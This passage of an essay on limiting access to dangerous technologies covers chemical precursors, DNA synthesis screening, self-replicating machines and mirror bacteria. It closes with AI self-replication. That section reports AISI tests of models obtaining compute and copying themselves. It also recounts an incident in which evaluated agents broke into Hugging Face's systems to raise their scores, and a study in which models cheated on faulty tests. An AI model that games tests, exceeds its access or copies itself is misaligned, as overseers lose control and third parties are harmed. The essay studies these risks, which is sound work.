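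American controls have been much less complete. In 2018 a committee of the US National Academies studied how to keep precursors from bomb-makers and found that federal rules largely did not cover retail sales, including those online. It compared several ways to control those sales, from voluntary measures to licences, and called for more analysis before the government chose between them. Coverage has since shrunk, because Congress let the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards lapse in July 2023. The programme had required high-risk industrial sites to secure their stocks and have staff checked against a terrorism watch list.

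Attacks with stolen industrial chemicals are too rare for the lapse to reveal much about whether the programme reduces them. Suppose there would be an average of two such attacks every ten years without the programme and one with it. The chance of seeing none in the three years after the lapse would be 55%, compared with 74% if the programme had continued. Three years without an attack would therefore be weak evidence that the country could do without the programme.

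The first EU rules on bomb ingredients had been in force for more than a year but did not stop attackers from using home-made explosives in Paris in November 2015 and in Brussels the following March. Those rules were weaker than the present ones, and nobody knows how many other plots they hindered. A shortage of good ingredients may also make some bombs fail, and a count of attacks would miss that effect.

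Dangerous materials have many substitutes. Bomb-makers can switch to a different chemical, as they did in Northern Ireland when the authorities restricted fertiliser in the 1970s, or pose as legitimate users. The man who bombed government offices in Oslo in 2011 had set up a farm business, which gave him an ordinary reason to buy fertiliser. Terrorists can also use a weapon other than explosives, as the attacker did who killed 86 people with a lorry in Nice in 2016, though it is unclear whether he would have used a bomb if he could have got one.

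The best evidence for precursor controls comes from suppliers reporting suspicious orders rather than just refusing them. In early 2011 a chemical supplier in North Carolina told the FBI about a suspicious order from Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas. Agents arrested him within weeks, and he is serving a life sentence for attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction. If the supplier had only refused the order, he could have tried another supplier. Precursor controls have prevented individual attacks but have had no measurable effect on the number of attacks overall.

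### How a DNA order is checked

Biologists order synthetic DNA by sending a company the sequence they want, and the company builds it chemically. Most of it goes into harmless research and new medicines, but someone could use the same service to help recreate a dangerous pathogen. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, date official concern about this risk to the early 2000s and mention that in 2006 somebody bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that hadn't vetted the order properly.

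Companies that screen orders for synthetic nucleic acids check both the sequence and the customer. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes the process from inside the industry. The company compares the order with sequences associated with pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds growing agreement that providers should verify every customer's identity but check legitimacy and purpose only for orders that contain a sequence of concern. This keeps the burden low for ordinary customers, nearly all of whom are honest.

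The larger gene synthesis companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to agree on a common screening procedure. According to Mehta and Hopkins, screening was common among major providers by 2024 but inconsistent among smaller ones. Gammack calls this an "honor system" and points out that a company that skips the checks may win the order. He wants compulsory rules, which would also hurt competitors that skip the checks. Mehta and Hopkins warn that such rules can favour large firms over small ones.

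Screening also has technical gaps. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) acknowledge in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that many current procedures need updating because of recent advances, including in AI.

### Machines that print DNA

A benchtop synthesiser lets a laboratory make its own DNA, so there may be no outside company to examine the order. Each machine is in effect another supplier, which weakens any control that relies on there being only a few suppliers.

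The United States is trying to build screening into DNA synthesis machines. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that under a policy issued in November 2026, a covered machine must refuse any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised. Manufacturers can allow limited offline use under conditions that the government has verified.

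But Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, worries that the policy applies only to new machines, Wang (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines but doesn't require them to. As with British steering locks, the gap will close only as fast as owners replace old equipment. Monrad and colleagues, who fund work on DNA security, wrote that, as far as they could tell, nobody works full-time on securing these machines.

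### The law in late 2026

The United States has had a national policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA since 5 November 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) says that anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers. No American law makes every supplier screen its orders. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and test the screening systems. The policy replaces a 2024 framework that relied largely on suppliers vouching for themselves.

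NTI, a non-profit group that campaigns for screening, reports that suppliers will have to verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal grants for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It depends heavily on NIST, whose duties under it are subject to available funding, and a later president could revise the policy.

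Screening rules tied to federal funding don't cover privately funded buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* points out that other laws already forbid supplying certain regulated sequences to unauthorised people, regardless of who is paying. A Senate bill would go much further by directing the Commerce Secretary to make gene synthesis providers screen both orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI wants Congress to merge the bill with a similar House bill and pass the result.

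Britain has guidance on screening nucleic acid orders but no compulsory rule. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes the guidance, which was published in October 2024 and covers users, suppliers and makers of benchtop machines. Under the guidance, customers should declare when an order contains a sequence of concern, and suppliers should have customers update their details every 18 months. Mehta and Hopkins note that it has nothing comparable to the American threat of lost funding.

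The European Union may end up with the strictest rule of the three. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to carry out screening, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* adds that the duties would also cover benchtop equipment. The Act is still a proposal, however. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports that health ministers first debated the regulation in June 2026, and OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026) shows that an Austrian parliamentary committee was still discussing it on 7 October. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027.

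### Half the orders, or half the danger

Supporters hope that American rules will have effects well beyond the United States. American buyers account for 30 to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers that want their business would have to comply. Mehta and Hopkins think this could plausibly reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. They wrote before the November policy, though, and their argument works best for a rule that covers the whole American market.

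Screening half the orders also doesn't halve the danger, because honest customers choose a supplier by price and speed, but somebody planning an attack would look for one that doesn't screen. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says that about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, which has no national screening policy, and warns that customers could send their orders to more permissive countries. Some large Chinese firms, including BGI, say that they follow the consortium's standards. An international technical standard has existed since 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that countries don't have to adopt it.

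Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of suppliers to be screening orders by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 90% of the suppliers that screen could recognise these sequences, a supplier chosen at random would screen effectively about 72% of the time. That is rather low when a single dangerous order that gets through could start a pandemic.

Two features of their plan make the figure less discouraging. They want to keep buyers uncertain which suppliers might let an order through, which applies the same principle as hiding tracking devices in cars. They also want suppliers to have better ways to report signs of misuse to the police. A refusal alone does the buyer little harm, but if suppliers report it, every failed attempt adds to the risk of arrest. Aldawsari was caught after a supplier reported a single order.

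DNA screening could not have had a measurable effect on attacks so far, because there is no publicly known attack with a pathogen made from synthetic DNA. There is also no good estimate of how much screening would delay an attacker. Gronvall told *Science* that there are many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch, so even perfect screening would leave other routes open. She wanted more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals, which would help against an attack by any route and against a natural outbreak.

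## Denying access to technology that can replicate itself

When something dangerous can copy itself, whether any get past customs matters much more than how many do. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes needs only 30 doublings, or ten hours, to become a billion, so someone who smuggles in one could have a billion by the next morning. Most dangerous things, like chips, don't multiply, so it matters how many get through.

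Suppose a stock doubles every *T* hours, and a measure denies people a share *f* of the starting stock. The stock will reach any given size later than it would have, by

*T* × log₂(1 / (1 − *f*))

Denying 99% leaves a hundredth of the stock, and it takes 6.6 doublings to multiply by a hundred.

| Share of starting stock denied | Delay in doublings | If doubling takes 20 minutes | If doubling takes a month |
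|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.3 | 1.1 hours | 3.3 months |
| 99% | 6.6 | 2.2 hours | 6.6 months |
| 99.99% | 13.3 | 4.4 hours | 13 months |
| 99.9999% | 19.9 | 6.6 hours | 20 months |

To raise the share of items they catch from 99% to 99.99%, the authorities have to catch 99 of every 100 they used to miss, and this delays the technology's spread by only another 6.6 doubling times.

The usual displacement rate, *D*, is a poor measure of harm when the technology can replicate itself. Against burglary, a *D* of 1% would be an excellent result, with one new burglary for every hundred prevented. But if a measure blocks a hundred releases of something that replicates and one of the people blocked succeeds by another route, then after seven doublings that one release exceeds the initial size of all hundred combined.

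Removing a self-replicating technology after it has spread is no easier. In 1950 Australian government scientists released a virus against the rabbits descended from Thomas Austin's imports. At first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected, but the survivors bred, resistance spread, and Australia still has rabbits. Killing 99% of a population can keep it below its original size if somebody repeats the killing at least once every six doublings and the survivors don't become harder to kill.

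Denial is much more effective when it applies to an input that every copy needs. Suppose each machine tries to make five copies of itself before it wears out, and each copy needs a part from a supplier who refuses 90% of requests. On average, each machine then makes half a copy. A thousand machines would produce about a thousand more over several generations and then die out. Any refusal rate above 80% would have the same result. Epidemiologists calculate how many people to vaccinate in the same way. A machine that never wore out could keep requesting parts, but if the requests set the pace, each doubling would take ten times as long.

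This assumes that the refusals are independent. If one machine finds a careless supplier and its copies inherit that supplier's address, the refusal rate falls for all of them. Ekblom compared offenders and designers to evolving predators and prey, and self-replicating machines could literally evolve in response to attempts to block them.

### Machines that depend on supplies

Self-replicating machines are the oldest of these worries and still the most hypothetical. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), a survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, traces the discussion of safeguards to *Engines of Creation*, a book by the American engineer Eric Drexler. Drexler imagined molecular machines that could build almost anything from individual atoms, including copies of themselves. Many scientists doubted that such machines were possible, and nobody has built one.

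Drexler, Merkle and others met in California in February 1999 to draft rules for nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute, which promotes the technology, published a draft in June 2000 stating that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, defined an autonomous replicator as a device that carries both the machinery to build a copy of itself and the instructions for doing so. A device that lacks either one can't replicate on its own.

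The guidelines give two ways to make a machine depend on something from outside to copy itself. In a "broadcast" design, the machine has no instructions of its own and runs on encrypted ones sent to it. In a "vitamin" design, it needs a fuel or substance that doesn't occur in nature. Either design adds a choke point the technology wouldn't otherwise have, because cutting off the transmission or the supply stops the copying, however many machines there are by then.

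In their 2004 paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, Chris Phoenix and Drexler went further, arguing that manufacturers don't need general-purpose replicators that extract their own energy. Manufacturers could instead arrange specialised molecular tools in a factory, like robots on an assembly line. Jacobstein compared a tool removed from such a factory to a light bulb removed from its socket. If the safe design is also the simplest and most efficient, as Jacobstein claimed, an honest manufacturer loses nothing by choosing it, which is rare among crime prevention measures.

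Both designs protect against accidents, but they do much less to stop someone from deliberately building a machine without the dependence. Jacobstein conceded that a determined and sophisticated group might manage this with considerable difficulty. He also pointed out that carbon, the likely raw material, is everywhere, so governments couldn't restrict it as they restrict uranium. Even a ban that was 99.99% effective could fail because of the remaining 0.01%.

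Jacobstein also worried about displacement by place, since rules that were too strict might push research underground or leave it to countries that ignored them. He preferred voluntary standards, which companies and researchers would score themselves on from 0 to 5, and cited the American guidelines on recombinant DNA, which privately funded laboratories followed although they didn't have to. That is a fair precedent for scientists who want to avoid an accident, but it has little bearing on the group he was most worried about. For that group he proposed defences that would work like an immune system, finding and disabling rogue replicators. He expected an arms race between the defences and the replicators, and warned that an attacker might turn the defences against the people they protected.

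### A probe that nobody can catch

Most of this discussion concerns replicators that stay on Earth, where somebody might still contain them. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) considered how easily a civilisation could use replicators that leave Earth to spread between galaxies. Instead of a fleet, it would send a small probe that lands on an asteroid or planet and builds what it needs there, including more probes. They assumed a replicator weighing 30 grams, though they noted that Freitas's far more conservative 1980 design weighed 500 tons.

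On their assumptions, one such probe would weigh 5 kilograms at launch, including the antimatter it needs to slow down on arrival. Launching it at 99% of the speed of light would take roughly 1% of the energy the world now uses in a year. A civilisation that had surrounded its sun with solar collectors would have enough energy to launch billions of them.

A launched probe would be very hard to recall. Even a radio signal, travelling at the speed of light, would need 99 years to make up a one-year head start on a probe going at 99% of that speed. The expansion of the universe would make catching the probe take longer and, past a certain distance, make it impossible. Armstrong and Sandberg thought that a group fleeing a dominant power could escape for good if it left fast enough and the power took too long to work out which way it had gone. The group could also send probes in every direction.

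They suggested that a power that wanted to stop others could get there first, by sending "police probes" to most of the reachable universe to wait unobtrusively and prevent unauthorised changes. In routine activity theory, this puts a guardian at every target, because nobody can be sure of stopping every offender at the start. But the guardians would also be self-replicating probes, so the power would have to use, on a vast scale, the technology it wanted to stop others from using even once.

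This all depends on technology that Armstrong and Sandberg expected only within the next few millennia, and they considered their assumption about intergalactic dust one of their weakest. By their estimate, a probe heading for the furthest galaxies at top speed would have about a 3% chance of avoiding a fatal collision, so a fugitive with a single probe would do better to aim for a nearer galaxy. Slow replication would also help the pursuers. Freitas's probe took 500 years to copy itself, and at that rate denying 99% of the starting stock would gain the pursuers about 3,300 years, a long time for policing but a short one on a galactic timescale.

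### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth mostly uses one form of each, with left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. Chemists can already make some of the mirror versions, but nobody has made a mirror bacterium, which would be built entirely from them.

In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota who had been working towards a mirror cell, and 37 colleagues warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. They argued that immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, as do many of the viruses and microbes that keep bacteria in check. A mirror bacterium might escape much of this recognition and cause lethal infections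 in people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create one unless strong new evidence showed that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts.

Much of the food in nature would have the wrong handedness for such a bacterium, so it might starve without supplied nutrients, as in the vitamin design. Adamala and colleagues thought this was not enough protection, because some common nutrients have no handedness. A laboratory could engineer a stricter dependence on supplied nutrients, but another laboratory could leave it out, as with Drexler's machines.

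Still, mirror life is about as good a candidate for denial as any replicator could be. It doesn't exist yet, and Adamala and colleagues thought it was at least a decade away and would take large investments, so the few groups that could make it mostly depend on grants. The likely substitute is also benign. Chemists in this field mostly want mirror molecules, which the body breaks down more slowly than ordinary ones and which might make longer-lasting drugs. They can pursue these without making a living cell, so denying them mirror bacteria probably wouldn't push them toward something worse, as losing OxyContin did to its users.

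This holds only if the restriction still allows the useful work, and since 2025 researchers have debated what to restrict. The hardest case is the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes assemble proteins in a cell, and a mirror one would let chemists make long mirror proteins that they now have to build piece by piece. It would also bring researchers closer to making a mirror cell.

Medicine would lose very little from a ban on only the final step, but an earlier ban would give governments more time to notice and stop a defector. Suppose there are ten steps and each takes a year. If everyone may complete the first nine, a defector needs one more year to finish. If everyone stops after the fifth, he needs five. The difference could be larger, because he may also find the later steps harder when colleagues aren't publishing their results.

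Some researchers object to drawing the line that early. They say that a mirror cell is too remote to justify holding up possible medicines, and that nobody has shown it would be as dangerous as described in the warning. The remoteness is a good reason not to restrict the early steps yet, but it doesn't count against banning the last step, which would disrupt little research now because nobody is close to it. It's true that nobody has shown this degree of danger, but nobody can test a whole mirror bacterium without making one. Researchers could still settle some of the disagreement well before anyone reached the disputed steps, by testing how immune cells respond to mirror molecules and how well ordinary bacteria grow on nutrients without handedness.

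For now, deliberate misuse of self-replicating technology is less of a worry than overconfidence about containing it. Building a replicator would take a decade of original chemistry, and a terrorist has easier options. A well-funded laboratory that sincerely believes its containment will hold is a more plausible source of an accident. Because a replicator can spread after a single release, one such laboratory could cause the harm even if every other laboratory held back, as in the unilateralist's curse, where the most optimistic of several independent actors can impose a risk on everyone.

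### AI systems that copy themselves

An AI model is a file, and a computer can copy a one-terabyte file over a fast connection in about 15 minutes. Running the copy is harder because it needs a suitable computer, which somebody normally has to pay for.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of whether AI models could replicate themselves without human help. The tests cover four things a model would need to do: obtain its own weights, obtain computing power, copy itself there, and keep its access. One task is to buy computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the institute's 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

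The tests are simplified versions of real tasks, and each covers only part of the process, so a 60% score doesn't mean that a model had a 60% chance of copying itself across the internet. The best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but poorly at copying themselves and keeping their access. Suppose a model had a 60% chance of passing each of the first two stages and a 10% chance of passing each of the last two. If the stages were independent, it would get through all four about 0.4% of the time, and it would also have to go unnoticed throughout. The UK AI Security Institute thought success in real conditions unlikely and had found no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

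Those results cover models released up to October 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher. An incident in July 2026 should also lower confidence that real conditions will stop them. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) recounts how AI agents in an OpenAI security evaluation reached the public internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were looking for ways to raise their scores, though, not for somewhere to copy themselves.

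Restricting the number of starting copies would achieve almost nothing. If computers were ready to run new copies and copying took a quarter of an hour, removing 99% of the copies would delay the spread by less than two hours. Computing power is the better target because every running copy needs it. One proposal is for sellers of computing power to check who their customers are, as banks do before opening an account. American rules already require some suppliers to ask who uses a data centre's advanced chips, but the purpose is to find Chinese companies, not runaway software.

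A seller who checks customers is much like the supplier of parts who refuses most requests. Software doesn't wear out, so a high refusal rate alone would only slow the copying. But if operators find and shut down stray copies, each copy has a limited life. If a copy can make five attempts to buy before somebody finds it, sellers have to refuse more than 80% of attempts for the copies to die out. If faster detection cuts that to two and a half attempts on average, refusing just over 60% is enough. Sellers therefore don't need perfect checks, as long as somebody is also looking for the copies that got through.

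The test results count against this proposal, because getting computing power is one of the things the models already did best. Some of the institute's tasks involve passing the identity checks that financial services use. The proposed checks would also cover only computing power that is sold. For models whose weights anyone can download, the first stage is already complete. The institute estimates that the best of these models are four to eight months behind the leading private ones.

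The institute's more modest claim is that strong safeguards against misuse on the most capable models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period between when defenders learn of a capability and when attackers can use it cheaply. This also seems right for replication, where defenders could use the time to get faster at finding stray copies.

### AI agents as offenders

Some criminologists have begun to treat AI agents as possible offenders as well as tools. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) argues that agents now plan and interact with one another autonomously enough to justify this, and asks whether theories written for humans will explain their behavior. Ozer and Nti tested one such theory, that a visible guardian prevents offending. They gave five AI models 20 small programming tasks, each with a test that contradicted the instructions, so that a model could pass every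 test only by cheating. In half of the 600 attempts, they included a note that a human auditor would review every change to the files. The odds of cheating were about 40% lower with the note, but the difference was not statistically significant after their planned correction for testing several hypotheses (*p* = 0.093).

The average hid large differences between models, although Ozer and Nti looked for these only afterwards. Two of the five models never cheated, with or without the note. One cheated in 97% of attempts without the note and 75% with it, and the note barely changed how often the other two cheated. Of two models added later, one cheated every time, with or without the note, and the other cheated in 57 of 60 attempts without it and 26 with it.

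A different change worked far better. Ozer and Nti added one sentence to the instructions telling all seven models that the instructions took priority over a faulty test, and assured them that reporting the conflict was acceptable. None of the models cheated in 280 further attempts. Clarke would recognise this as removing an excuse. But the researchers had written the conflict themselves, so they knew exactly what the models would face. An operator who gives an agent real work usually won't know which conflicts it will meet.
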